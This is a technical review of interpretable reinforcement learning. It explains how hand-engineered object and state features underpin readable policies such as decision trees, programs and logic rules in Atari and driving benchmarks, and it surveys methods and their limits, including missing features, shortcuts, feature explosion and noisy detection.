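# Hand-engineered state features in interpretable reinforcement learning, and methods that do without them

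## States, observations and readable policies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers have applied it to games, robots and many other problems that require a sequence of decisions. Most current agents choose actions with a neural network, a function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers that nobody can read as a set of reasons. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) note in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that engineers find it hard to verify such an agent or predict its behaviour, which often keeps it out of real-world use. Interpretable reinforcement learning is the attempt to build agents whose decisions a person can follow.

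Many agents in this field are readable because, before training, a person turned the raw input, such as a video-game picture, into a few named quantities, such as the horizontal position of a ball. The agent then learned a short rule over those quantities. We need some terms from decision theory to understand how much this preparation contributes and what an agent could use instead.

### The decision process

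The standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T, a reward function R and a discount factor γ. A state fully describes the environment at one moment. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. This probability depends only on s and a, not on the earlier history. R assigns a number to each step, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

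The video game Pong is a convenient example. It has been a common test since Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, released software that lets a program play games for the Atari 2600 home console. In the version that Farama's *Pong* page documents, the agent controls the right paddle and the computer the left. The agent gains a point when the ball passes the opponent's paddle and loses one when the ball passes its own.

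A policy is the rule that maps what the agent receives to an action. Researchers compare policies by their return, the discounted sum of rewards from a given moment onward, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. If γ is 0.99, a point that the agent wins 60 steps after r₁ adds 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55, to the return. The value function V(s) is the average return from state s under a given policy. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the average return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. While the ball is on the far side of the court, Q is nearly equal for all actions because the agent still has time to correct a bad move. Just before the ball reaches the paddle, Q differs widely between actions because a wrong one loses the point.

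### What the agent receives

In the basic model, the agent has access to the state itself, but many agents receive only observations. An observation is what the agent receives at one moment, such as a camera image or a game frame, and it may leave out part of the state. When it does, the problem is usually called a partially observable Markov decision process (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*).

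*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds at least 45 Atari games as open code. The code's documentation, which spells the name JAXAtari, lists 14 variables in the state of Pong, including the positions and speeds of both paddles, the ball's position and its velocity in each direction, the two scores, some counters and a key for random numbers. The observation passed to an agent contains only the positions and sizes of the paddles and ball, plus the scores. Because it leaves out velocities, a single observation doesn't show whether the ball is approaching or moving away, although the right move may depend on that.

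*State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that a single screen is not a state in most Atari games, but that the games are deterministic, so the whole history of play determines the next screen. In the current default version of Pong, the history does not fully determine the next screen, because the game repeats the previous action with probability 0.25 instead of taking the one the agent chose. In practice, researchers give the agent several recent frames at once so that it can work out motion by comparing them.

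### Pong in three encodings

A sensible rule is to move up if the ball is above the paddle. The computer opponent in the rebuilt game follows something close to it, moving two pixels towards the ball's height on seven of every eight steps. How the rule is written depends on the form of the information it uses.

The first form is pixels. A colour frame has 210 rows, 160 columns and three colour values per pixel, which makes 100,800 numbers, and none of them is labelled as part of the ball. Written by hand for the colours in JAXAtari, the rule would roughly involve finding a patch between the two walls that is two pixels wide and four high with the colour values 236, 236, 236, finding a green patch 16 pixels high in columns 140 to 143, and pressing up if the first patch starts in a higher row. The search for the first patch has to stay between the walls because the walls and the score digits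 have the same colour as the ball. A neural network that plays from pixels has to learn some equivalent of this rule, and what it learns is spread across its weights.

The second form is the console's working memory, 128 bytes in total. This comes close to the full state: to save a game exactly, the software of Bellemare and colleagues stores the memory together with the processor's registers and address counters. If byte i holds the ball's height and byte j the paddle's, and both count from the same origin, the rule is very short:

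```
if byte[i] < byte[j]: UP
```

Nothing in the memory shows which bytes i and j are. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019), Anand, Racah and colleagues found such addresses from annotated reconstructions of the games' program code. For Pong they labelled six variables: one coordinate for the agent's paddle, one for the opponent's, two for the ball, and the two scores.

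The third form is a list of objects. At the start of a game in JAXAtari it contains these values:

```
ball        x=78    y=115   width=2   height=4
paddle      x=140   y=96    width=4   height=16
opponent    x=16    y=115   width=4   height=16
score       0 : 0
```

Here y increases from the top of the screen downwards, so "above" means a smaller y. The rule becomes "if ball.y < paddle.y: UP". At the start, ball.y is 115 and paddle.y is 96, so the paddle does not move up.

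Researchers call such a list an object-centric representation, a description of a scene as objects with properties such as class, position and size. Each entry, for instance ball.y, is a symbolic feature, a named quantity whose meaning a person knows. However, the name does not guarantee that the feature contains what it describes. In the PyGame Learning Environment's *Source code for ple.games.pong*, a separate hand-made version of the game, the fields called "ball_velocity_x" and "ball_velocity_y" contain the ball's position. A person reading a policy that used those fields would misunderstand it, even though its rules were legible.

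Privileged state information consists of facts about the state that a simulator or a human supplies and that the agent could not read directly from its own sensors. An agent uses such information when a simulator gives it the memory or the object list, whereas a human player has only the screen. An object list that the agent's own software computes from the screen is not privileged, even if it contains the same numbers.

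A neural agent encodes each observation as an embedding, a vector of numbers whose individual coordinates usually have no name. Anand and colleagues used embeddings of 256 numbers per frame and trained simple linear classifiers to recover the labelled variables from them. For Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, classifiers using an encoder trained without labels scored an average of 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.17 for always guessing the most common value. The embedding therefore contained much of the information, but a person needed labels and an extra classifier to extract it.

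### Three forms of readable policy

A decision tree is a series of tests, each of which leads either to another test or to an action. With dy standing for ball.y minus paddle.y, a tree for Pong could be:

```
1. dy < 0 ?    yes: UP      no: go to 2
2. dy > 12 ?   yes: DOWN    no: stay
```

The number 12 is the paddle's height minus the ball's, so the paddle stays still whenever the ball is level with some part of it. In the opening position dy is 19 and the paddle moves down. The example depends on someone having supplied dy. A standard tree compares one feature at a time with a fixed number, a limitation that Milani and colleagues list among its drawbacks. It cannot compare ball.y with paddle.y directly, so given only those two values, it would need a long series of tests to approximate the same rule.

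A short program can do its own arithmetic. The next one estimates where the ball is heading:

```
aim = ball.y + 3 * (ball.y - ball.previous_y)
return UP if aim < paddle.y else DOWN
```

If the paddle is at 96 and the ball has just risen from 104 to 100, aim is 88 and the paddle moves up, while the tree above would have kept it still. The program needs the ball's previous position. An object record may well include this, as it does in OCAtari's *RAM extraction mode*, which reads objects from game memory.

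Weighted logic rules combine statements that can be true to a degree:

```
0.9   up    if above(ball, paddle) and approaching(ball)
0.8   down  if below(ball, paddle)
```

In one simple scheme, an action's score is its rule's weight multiplied by the truth values of the rule's conditions. Suppose "above" has the value 0.7, "approaching" 1.0 and "below" 0.3. Then "up" scores 0.63, "down" scores 0.24, and the agent moves up. Words like "above" are concepts, which are human-understandable properties or relations used as inputs to a decision. The function that decides from data whether a concept holds is its grounding. A programmer can write the grounding by hand as a comparison of coordinates, or a neural network can learn it, as in a concept bottleneck, where the decision uses only the output of a layer that predicts concepts. When the grounding is learned, the rules may be easy to read, but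 the meaning of "above" is encoded in a neural network.

### Distillation, and explanations added afterwards

Researchers can train a readable policy directly from reward, or they can use distillation, which means training a simple, readable policy to imitate a neural one. In distillation, they let an ordinary neural agent play, record each situation and the action it took, and then fit a tree or program that predicts the action from the situation. The readable policy is therefore learned by classification rather than by trial and error.

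VIPER (Bastani and colleagues, 2018) trains a series of trees and samples the training situations by how critical they are. Milani and colleagues give this measure as V(s) minus the lowest Q(s, a) over all actions, which is how much the agent would lose by making the worst possible move. In Pong, the difference is close to zero while the ball is far away and large when it is about to pass the paddle, so the tree has to be right mainly in the second case. PIRL, from the same year, searches over short programs for one whose outputs are close to the network's.

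Trees are the most common choice for imitating an opaque policy. Saulières, whose survey covers papers up to 2024, counts 17 works that do this with a tree, 5 with a program and 2 with rules. Among works that learn a readable policy directly, 12 use rules, 10 use trees and 3 use programs. A likely reason for the difference is that the yes-or-no tests in a tree do not suit the gradient methods used to train neural networks, whereas fitting a tree to labelled examples is an old and easy task.

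A distilled tree learns only from situations that came up while the neural agent was playing, and it may fail in others. If the tree replaces the network, readers of the tree see the actual policy, and any loss in skill shows up in the score. If the network goes on playing, the tree is an explanation added afterwards, and Milani and colleagues warn that such an explanation describes the approximation rather than the original. A tree that matches the network on 95 moves out of 100 doesn't explain the other five, which may be the ones that lose the game.

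Researchers call a policy that is readable by construction "intrinsic" and an explanation added afterwards "post-hoc". Post-hoc explanations include saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced an action, and sentences that a model generates about its own moves. Milani and colleagues are sceptical of both, because people draw highly subjective conclusions from saliency maps and a generated sentence can sound plausible even if it is unrelated to how the agent decided.

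### Vocabulary and amount

The form of an agent's input is easy to confuse with how much of the state it contains. A policy may receive the state as pixels, bytes, embedding coordinates or named quantities, and in Pong this choice does not determine how much of the state the policy receives.

| Input for one decision | Named quantities? | Includes the ball's direction? |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | No | No |
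| Four frames in a row | No | Yes, by comparison |
| 128 bytes of memory | Not until someone labels them | Yes |
| Object list for one moment | Yes | No |
| Object list with previous positions | Yes | Yes |
| Heights of ball and paddle only | Yes | No |

More information does not necessarily help an agent if it is awkwardly encoded, even when readability is no concern. In 2012 Bellemare and colleagues trained simple linear agents on the screen and others on the individual bits of memory, including every pair of bits. The memory agent had nearly the whole state available but, to their surprise, did not do better overall. It scored 44 points in Boxing, against 16 for the best screen-based agent, but 3,281 against 6,459 in H.E.R.O. They attributed this to structure in the picture that is hard to recover from the bits. Those learners were weak by present standards, and a deep network might well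 close the gap, but it would do so by building its own encoding, which a person would then have to interpret.

Designers can also reduce the amount of information on purpose. Partial perception restricts the policy to a selected part of the available input at each step. In the last row of the table, for example, the policy sees only two heights, so it can never react to the opponent. The same restriction works on pixels, without named features. If an agent may use only a few patches of the frame, a person still has no names for what the agent found in them, but does know which parts of the screen could not have affected the move.

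## Why readable policies need named state variables

Decision trees, programs and logic rules all consist of conditions, and a person can follow a condition only if they know what its variables stand for. A reader can understand "ball.y < paddle.y", but if the two numbers were unnamed, they couldn't tell what the comparison meant in the game.

### Conditions on pixels

In a decision tree trained directly on Pong frames, each test compares one colour value with a threshold, for example "is the red value at row 115, column 78 above 200?" Because the ball is two pixels wide and four high, the answer is yes for only eight of its thousands of possible positions, and even a yes gives no information about the paddle.

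If the answer is no, the tree has to test another pixel. It must test every second column of every fourth row so that the ball cannot lie between tested pixels. That takes about 4,000 tests for a whole frame, or somewhat fewer if it tests only the area between the walls, and each of them needs further tests below it to find the paddle. The tree in the earlier example needed only two tests with the single variable dy, the difference in height between the ball and the paddle.

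Nobody can read a tree of that size. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml et al., 2026) describes even a policy with 16 rules and 46 conditions as difficult to read, although its conditions have names such as "oxygen low". The paper cites the common estimate that people can keep about seven items in mind at once. A shorter pixel tree would not be much easier to read, because no small group of pixel tests corresponds to "the ball is above the paddle". In a game with more objects, a bright pixel might belong to a diver, a shark or a missile, so the meaning of one test would depend on all the tests before it.

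The Atari 2600's memory has only 128 bytes, but a rule over raw bytes can still be obscure. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) point out in *OCAtari* that some games pack an object's orientation, offset and category into a single byte. A threshold on that byte would mix all three. In their view, such inputs make it impossible to interpret an agent's decisions.

### Sensors for programs, variables for trees

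In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) used their program search, PIRL, to drive a car in the racing simulator TORCS. TORCS can supply up to 89 sensor readings and a camera image, but they used 29 of the readings and no image.

They also wrote a "sketch", which is a grammar that limits the programs the search may consider. In TORCS, a program could contain if-then-else conditions on sensor readings, and each branch had to be a PID controller, a standard engineering formula that pushes a measured quantity towards a target. The search chose the conditions and the numbers by imitating a trained neural driver. One of the resulting programs controls the accelerator with only two of the 29 sensors. Slightly rearranged, it looks like this:

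```
target = 0.44 if -0.001 < TrackPos < 0.001 else 0.40
error  = target - RPM
accelerate = 3.97 * error
           + 0.01 * (sum of the last five errors)
           + 48.79 * (previous RPM - RPM)
```

TrackPos is the car's position relative to the centre line of the track, and RPM is its engine speed on a scale from 0 to 1. The program sets a slightly higher target engine speed when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track. An engineer can read this rule and also prove things about it. Verma and colleagues proved that if the last few engine-speed readings change by less than 0.006 in total, the accelerator command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. This guarantee is useful because engineers care about engine speed.

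Without the sketch, twelve hours of searching produced no program that could finish a race on either of two tracks. With it, the program took about 62 seconds per lap on the easier track, compared with 54 for the neural driver, and 159 seconds on the harder one, compared with 110. However, the programs also finished on four tracks they had not trained on, while the neural drivers crashed on all four.

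Verma and colleagues tested only symbolic inputs and leave perception to future work. Their program reads two sensors. A real car measures one of these, its engine speed, but it would have to estimate the other, its distance from the centre line, with a camera or a precise map.

Tree distillation has the same requirement. In VIPER, the tree compares state variables with fixed numbers, and the Pong example of Bastani and colleagues used a version of the game with a symbolic state space. The neural network that a tree imitates can in principle play from pixels, but someone would then have to describe each situation twice, as a frame for the network and as a list of variables for the tree.

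### Logic rules and valuation functions

Logic rules need objects and also relations between them. Delfosse, Shindo and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, introduced NUDGE, a method that learns weighted rules. One of their test games is GetOut, where the agent has to fetch a key and then reach a door while avoiding an enemy. NUDGE learned this rule, among others:

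```
right(agent) :- type(O1, agent), type(O2, key),
                not has_key(O1), on_right(O2, O1)
```

The sign ":-" means "if", and O1 and O2 stand for objects. The agent should go right if it does not have the key and the key is to its right.

NUDGE finds such rules by starting with a very general rule for each action and adding one condition at a time. It keeps the candidates that agree best with a trained neural policy, then adjusts their weights through trial and error. But it can only add conditions from a list the researchers wrote for each game. The list for GetOut has six entries: an object's type, "close by", "on the left", "on the right", "has the key" and "does not have the key". If a game depended on a relation missing from the list, more training would not produce it. Delfosse, Shindo and colleagues acknowledge that NUDGE needs a sufficiently expressive language. An earlier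 method, Neural Logic RL (2019), could invent new relations, but nobody had specified what they meant, which made the rules hard to interpret.

Named relations also make a policy easy to edit. In the game 3Fishes, the agent eats a smaller fish and avoids a bigger one. In a variant, colour decides which fish is safe. After "is bigger" was replaced with "same colour" in the rules, the agent scored 3.26 without retraining, while a neural agent scored −0.37. The variant is somewhat easier than the original because the dangerous fish is smaller, but the neural network could not be edited in a comparable way.

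A valuation function grounds each relation by turning data about objects into a truth value between 0 and 1. For "close by", NUDGE takes the positions of two objects and classifies the distance between them.

Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, print several of these functions in full. Their examples include Seaquest, an Atari game in which the player steers a submarine, shoots sharks, collects divers and has to surface before the oxygen runs out. One of their example rules is:

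```
0.42   up(X) :- above(Diver, Agent)
```

The valuation function for "above" amounts to this:

```
above = sigmoid((player_y - diver_y) / gamma) * p
sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(-z))
```

Here p is the probability that the diver is present, and gamma sets how quickly the truth value changes with height. Suppose gamma is 10, p is 1, the player is at y = 120 and the diver is at y = 90. Because y increases downwards, the diver is higher on the screen. The truth value is sigmoid(3), or 0.95, so the rule adds 0.42 × 0.95, or 0.40, to the score for "up". The truth value would be 0.5 if both were at the same height, and 0.05 if the diver were 30 pixels below the player. If the programmer had swapped the two heights by mistake, the rule would look the same even though "above" would mean "below".

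The valuation functions can matter more than the weights. In the trained Seaquest policy that Shindo and colleagues print, all six action rules have weights between 0.21 and 0.24, so the differences between action scores come almost entirely from the truth values. One rule is to surface when the agent has collected all the divers it can carry. The printed function for "all divers collected" is sigmoid(1 / (6 − n)), where n is the number of divers on board. This gives 0.54 for no divers, 0.73 for five and 1 for six, so the rule is always at least half active. A reader would expect a value close to 0 for an empty submarine. The printed helper function for closeness even increases with distance, although unprinted code may reverse it. In both cases, a person would have to read the function to find out what the rule does.

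The researchers had to define NUDGE's valuation functions themselves. In BlendRL, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o wrote the relations, rules and functions. This saved programming, but much of the strategy still came from people. The researchers gave GPT-4o example rules from NUDGE and instructions in English, such as to go up to a diver if the player is deeper, the diver is visible and there is still room on board. GPT-4o mainly translated these instructions into logic and code. GRAIL, a later system, learns its valuation functions instead.

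BlendRL also addresses the problem of missing concepts. Shindo and colleagues deliberately left shooting out of their instructions and added a neural policy that plays from pixels. The agent chooses its action from a mixture:

```
policy = beta * neural policy + (1 - beta) * logic policy
```

Further rules set beta, for example by favouring the neural policy when an enemy is close. In Seaquest, the mixture scored 4,204 points, compared with 64 for NUDGE with the same action rules and 837 for a purely neural agent. NUDGE's low score shows how much an incomplete vocabulary can limit a readable policy. The mixture avoids this limit, but it makes many of its decisions near enemies with an unreadable network.

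### Who supplies the objects

A person or program also has to supply the objects and their coordinates. For Atari games, one source is AtariARI, an interface that Anand and colleagues built from annotated program code. It gives the memory addresses of selected variables in 22 games. *OCAtari* reports that AtariARI provides all the necessary information about objects in 16 of them.

A single memory address is not always enough to find an object's position. In the ladder-climbing game Kangaroo, several bytes together determine the player's position, and the game stores height as a category instead of a coordinate. Delfosse and colleagues therefore designed OCAtari to return a ready-made list of objects with their classes, positions, sizes and colours. OCAtari can produce this list in two ways.

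Atari games draw most objects in a few fixed colours, so the vision method searches the picture for patches of those colours. When objects share a colour, it uses prior knowledge about their positions to distinguish them. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle has the same colour as a score display, but the paddle always stays within a certain area. The method covered 46 games when the researchers described it. It misses hidden or blinking objects.

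The memory method covered 44 games. To find the relevant bytes, the researchers let people, random agents and trained agents play while the vision method tracked the objects. They looked for correlations between each object's properties and each of the 128 bytes. They could also change a byte and see what changed on the screen. Once they had found the bytes, they had to write code to turn their values into coordinates. In River Raid, this meant adding an offset for the player's plane and reconstructing other positions from a grid.

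For each game, a person has to decide which objects count, enter their colours and likely positions, identify the bytes and write the conversions. OCAtari mostly counts small things the agent can interact with, and treats walls and mazes as background. This hardly matters in Pong, but in Ms. Pac-Man it leaves the maze out of the object list. An agent that receives only the list has to learn the layout from its own collisions and successes.

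Delfosse and colleagues tested the memory method by comparing its output with the vision method's over 500 frames of play by agents. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of reported objects that are correct with the share of actual objects that the method finds. The scores averaged 94% over seven games, ranging from 87% in Ms. Pac-Man to 99% in Tennis. These figures measure agreement between two methods from the same team, with no independent human labels. Two detections counted as a match if their centres were within five pixels, which is more than the height of the ball in Pong.

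Some of the disagreement favours the memory method, because it keeps track of ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man during the frames when they blink and a human player cannot see them. The agent therefore receives privileged information about where the ghosts are, and it also does not have to find them itself.

The memory method is also about 50 times faster than the vision method, which matters when an agent trains on millions of frames. BlendRL and NUDGE's Atari tests both used OCAtari to get their objects.

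### NEXUS and the same assumption in 2026

Newer systems still start from supplied objects. Emunds and colleagues introduce NEXUS, which uses readable rules to choose a skill and a neural network to carry it out. They state that their experiments assume already extracted objects and give the agent symbolic states directly. These states come from the JAXAtari simulator and, for a third test game called Crafter, from a similar program.

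In Seaquest, the skills are surfacing, fighting enemies and rescuing divers. The rules select surfacing if the oxygen is low or the submarine is full. Otherwise, they select fighting if an enemy is close, rescuing if a diver is available, and fighting if neither applies. Each skill has its own neural network and reward function. In another version of NEXUS, several skills can be admissible at once, and a learned value function selects among them.

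The resulting set of rules is very short. Emunds and colleagues count four rules and four conditions for NEXUS, with an average of 3 checks per decision, compared with 16 rules, 46 conditions and about 24 checks for a NUDGE policy. The comparison favors NEXUS in two ways. It leaves out the neural networks, which choose every movement, and it assumes that NUDGE checks its rules in order, whereas NUDGE evaluates all of them and combines the results.

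The results below are averages from the researchers' tests. PPO and PQN are neural learning methods without readable rules. The simplified version of Seaquest has no threats.

| Agent | Seaquest: score | Seaquest: divers | Simplified Seaquest: score | Kangaroo: score | Kangaroo: level completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 915 | 6.7 | 0 | 550 | 33% |
| PQN | 1,361 | 4.8 | 0 | 950 | 47% |
| NUDGE | 47 | 4.1 | 113 | 1,522 | 110% |
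| BlendRL | 2,139 | 15.8 | 24,756 | 1,956 | 102% |
| NEXUS, rules only | 2,229 | 12.4 | 9,417 | 1,030 | 84% |
| NEXUS, rules and learned choice | 2,186 | 10.8 | 2,483 | 909 | 86% |

PPO and PQN mostly learned to shoot, so they scored nothing once no targets were left. NEXUS with fixed rules moved on to rescuing divers. But the older BlendRL outperformed NEXUS on most of these measures, as NUDGE did in Kangaroo. The averages are uncertain, particularly BlendRL's 24,756, which has a standard deviation of more than 29,000.

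Emunds and colleagues attribute the older methods' success in simplified games to extensive hand-made logic. They say NEXUS needs less of it because a language model proposes the skills, reward functions and rules from the game's manual. For Seaquest and Kangaroo, they used GPT-4o and then corrected its output, including by setting distance and resource thresholds and changing the order of the rules. "Enemy close" is therefore still a condition on coordinates with a threshold that a person approved, much like a valuation function in NUDGE.

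All the neural agents in this comparison also trained on object lists. The results show how well different methods use a supplied state, but not what it would take to obtain that state from the screen.

### Can perception wait?

Setting perception aside helps researchers diagnose failures. If an agent receives correct objects and still loses, the fault must lie in its rules or its vocabulary. When a single network maps pixels to actions, detection errors are hard to tell from bad decisions. Supplied objects also reduce the computation that experiments need and let different teams compare their rule-learning methods on the same inputs. Delfosse and colleagues suggest training the decision-making component on objects from memory, then fine-tuning it with a neural object detector.

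Object lists can contain enough information for an agent to play Atari games well. In eight games, agents that received only the positions of moving objects in the last two frames did at least as well as agents that used the same learning algorithm on pixels.

Emunds and colleagues add that detectors are improving. They cite SAM 2, which outlines objects in images and videos and reaches up to 90% on a standard accuracy measure for objects it was not specifically trained on. However, a rule needs more than outlines, so another component has to identify one shape as a diver and another as an oxygen gauge, and read the gauge.

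Outside a simulator, the state is not directly available. OCAtari's method for finding variables requires a machine whose memory researchers can read and overwrite, and its vision method requires objects with fixed colours. A street camera provides neither, so a detector would have to identify the objects instead. The detector will make mistakes, and a policy trained only on perfect object data has not been trained to handle them.

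Both BlendRL and NEXUS have been through simple tests with faulty object detection. Shindo and colleagues hid each object with a probability of between 10% and 50% after training, and BlendRL's scores fell considerably. If a nearby enemy was hidden, the agent could wrongly leave control to its logic rules, which had no instructions for fighting. Emunds and colleagues replaced 10% of detections with the object's previous position and added random errors of about three pixels. In Seaquest, all agents performed much worse when these errors were introduced only after training, but NEXUS lost little if it had also trained with them. In Kangaroo, scores surprisingly went up, perhaps because the noise made the agents explore more.

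Training with errors therefore seems to help, but random errors are probably easier to cope with than those of a real detector, which may miss the same kind of object every time it is partly hidden. Some researchers have since measured how much an agent's performance drops when it uses extracted objects instead of the true ones. Even a good detector also has to report every property the policy's rules use. If an engineer adds the condition "the diver is facing left" to a rule, someone has to extend a detector that reports only positions before the new rule can work.

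## Choosing the right features

Hand-engineered features can be flawed in four ways. They may omit a quantity that the task depends on, or include an irrelevant one that happens to predict the right action during training. There may be too many of them for a learning algorithm to search or for a person to read. Their values may also be inaccurate.

### A needed quantity is missing

Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020), in *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, tested what happens when a plausible list of features leaves something out. They simulated 11 vehicles that had to avoid collisions on a shared track with junctions. They wrote a controller to choose each vehicle's acceleration, then trained decision trees to imitate it, so they knew that the controller used exactly six features, including the vehicle's speed, its distance to the next junction, and the gaps between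 it and other vehicles approaching that junction.

One tree received a different list of features, meant to resemble what someone without knowledge of the task might think useful: the distance, direction, speed and heading of nearby vehicles. None of these features describes a junction. The tree imitated the controller less accurately than trees with the right features, and when it drove the vehicles itself, it did very badly on a test that counted collisions and traffic jams. More training data would not have helped, because the tree receives the same input in two situations that differ only in where the next junction is.

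Whether a list is complete also depends on the kind of policy that uses it. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents called SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents), which decide in three stages:

1. An object extractor turns the recent frames into a list of objects with properties such as class, position, previous position and colour.
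2. A relation extractor applies functions that people wrote in advance, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. An action selector chooses a move from these results alone.

The researchers concentrated on the second and third stages and took the objects from OCAtari. They trained the action selector as a small neural network, then distilled it into a decision tree with VIPER. When they removed the relations, the tree agents got worse in six of nine Atari games, whereas agents that kept the neural network were noticeably affected in only one. Unlike a network, a standard tree cannot directly compare two coordinates to work out the distance between them.

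Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, create such comparisons automatically. Their method, INTERPRETER, distils a neural policy into a decision tree and prints the tree as a Python program. Each test uses either one feature or the difference between two, as in this line from its Pong program:

```
if Player.y - Ball.y <= -0.59:
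```

With 64 nodes, these programs matched or beat the neural policies in six of eight Atari games. Trees limited to single-feature tests performed much worse, even when they were large.

Subtracting one feature from another only helps if the agent has been given both. Kohler and colleagues point out that an agent in Seaquest cannot learn to react to its oxygen level if nobody has encoded the oxygen bar, and they concede that it is generally hard to identify the features a task requires. Ms. Pac-Man is harder still because the agent needs information about the shape of the maze. The relations in SCoBots describe objects as if they were in open space. A ghost ten pixels away may be harmless if there is a wall in between, but the agent can't tell this from distances or speeds. Delfosse and colleagues leave mazes to future work and suggest adding a path-finding method.

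### An irrelevant quantity invites a shortcut

SCoBots also revealed a previously unreported problem in Pong. In the extracted tree, moves depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles, and the agent largely ignored the ball. This works because the computer opponent keeps moving its paddle towards the ball's height. Over 100,000 frames played by a random agent, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable signal.

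To confirm this, Delfosse and colleagues used a version of the game in which the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. Both the SCoBots and neural agents trained on pixels fell to the level of random play. Saliency maps for the neural agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which wrongly suggested that the agents were playing for sensible reasons.

The researchers then removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained a new agent. It scored 17.5 points in the normal game, compared with 17.2 before, and it could also play against the invisible opponent.

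One of the six tests in INTERPRETER's Pong program used the same shortcut, comparing Enemy.y with a fixed number. Kohler and colleagues replaced Enemy.y with Ball.y, without retraining or changing anything else. The edited program did as well as the original in the normal game and no longer did worse in a variant where the opponent stops moving after returning the ball.

Both repairs depended on a person who read the policy and knew enough about Pong to be suspicious. The problem doesn't show in the score, because the shortcut wins games as long as the opponent behaves as it did in training. Deleting the feature also has a drawback, since an agent that cannot see the opponent's paddle can never learn to aim away from it, as good human players do.

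### There are too many features

One response to the risk of missing a feature is to supply many and let the learning algorithm choose, as Bewley and colleagues did in their traffic study. They defined eight basic operations, such as finding the next junction ahead of a vehicle or subtracting one speed from another, and applied them up to six times in a row. This produced 308 features, of which the controller needed six. With light pruning, the learned tree's accuracy was within 0.25% of that of a tree given only the right six. However, the researchers had chosen the eight operations so that they could generate those six features, and nobody could be sure of doing that for an unfamiliar policy.

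The number of candidates grows quickly when features are combined. OCAtari's description of Seaquest gives INTERPRETER 172 features, which form 14,706 pairs. In the games with the most features, the tree-learning step ran out of memory. Kohler and colleagues therefore mask idle features, which never change, such as the horizontal position of a paddle in Pong or of the ladders in Kangaroo. A constant cannot help to tell two situations apart, and any comparison with it can be written as a comparison with a fixed threshold. In Seaquest, masking leaves 54 features and 1,431 pairs. It does not remove shortcuts such as the opponent's paddle in Pong, because that paddle moves.

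Long lists also affect what a person can read. In a survey of 19 machine-learning practitioners, INTERPRETER's Pong policy received higher ratings for clarity and trust than policies from three other methods. But Pong has few objects. The Seaquest program that Kohler and colleagues print contains this test:

```
if Player_0.prev_x - Submarine_0.prev_y <= 0.13:
```

One feature is the player's horizontal position minus an enemy submarine's vertical position. Both positions are clearly named, but their difference corresponds to nothing a player would recognise. Among thousands of such pairs, some are bound to fit the training data by chance.

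Experts can shorten the list of features by hand. For the guided version of SCoBots, Delfosse and colleagues removed colours and straight-line distances in all nine games, and in some games they kept only the two or four objects nearest to the player. In Seaquest they also removed all relations, and training time fell from 25 hours to 9 while the score rose from 1,055 to 2,411. Kangaroo and Skiing improved as well, but the researchers had also added extra rewards, so the gains cannot be credited to pruning alone. In Boxing, where they had removed previous positions and speeds, the score dropped from 97 to 69, probably because the agent could no longer tell how the boxers were moving.

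### The values are noisy

Delfosse and colleagues simulated an imperfect object extractor by hiding 5% of objects and adding random errors with a standard deviation of three pixels to each coordinate. Agents trained with these errors learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo. However, these agents used the neural action selector. A decision tree may be more fragile because a small error can push a value across a threshold.

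Errors also add up when features are computed from other features. Suppose the ball's position has an independent error of three pixels in each frame. The difference between two positions then has an error of 3 × √2, or about 4.2 pixels. If the ball moves four pixels per frame, the computed velocity has the wrong sign about one time in six. "Approaching" is therefore a much less reliable feature than "above", even though both come from the same detector.

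### Selecting features by their effect on decisions

In these studies, people or a general-purpose tree algorithm chose the features. In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) propose Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), an algorithm designed specifically to choose them. DRS selects a fixed number k of concepts from a bank of candidates, each of which is a yes-or-no question such as "is the paddle in the upper half?"

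There are too many combinations of concepts to try them all. The bank for Pong has 228 concepts, and there are more than 10⁵⁴ ways to choose 57 of them. Testing each combination would require training a policy. Raman and colleagues also prove that finding the best combination is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case.

This approach treats a set of concepts as a state abstraction, a rule for grouping states. States with the same values for all the selected concepts are grouped together, and the policy must act the same way in all of them. A concept is relevant to decisions if removing it would merge states that require different actions.

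To measure how harmful a merger is, the researchers define the Q-distance between two states s and t. It is the largest difference between their action values for any one action:

```
D(s, t) = max over actions a of |Q(s, a) - Q(t, a)|
```

The abstraction error, ε, of a set of concepts is the largest Q-distance between any two states that the set puts in the same group. If ε is 0, the grouping hides nothing that affects future reward. Otherwise, the following bound limits the loss in every state:

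```
V(s) of the best policy - V(s) of the best concept-based policy
    <= 2 * epsilon / (1 - gamma)^2
```

Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman derived this bound in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017). Merging states can distort the estimated value of an action by up to ε/(1 − γ), so choosing the action that looks best can lose up to twice that amount in a single decision. The agent may make such a mistake at every step, and the discounted sum over all steps contributes another factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is why the bound contains a square.

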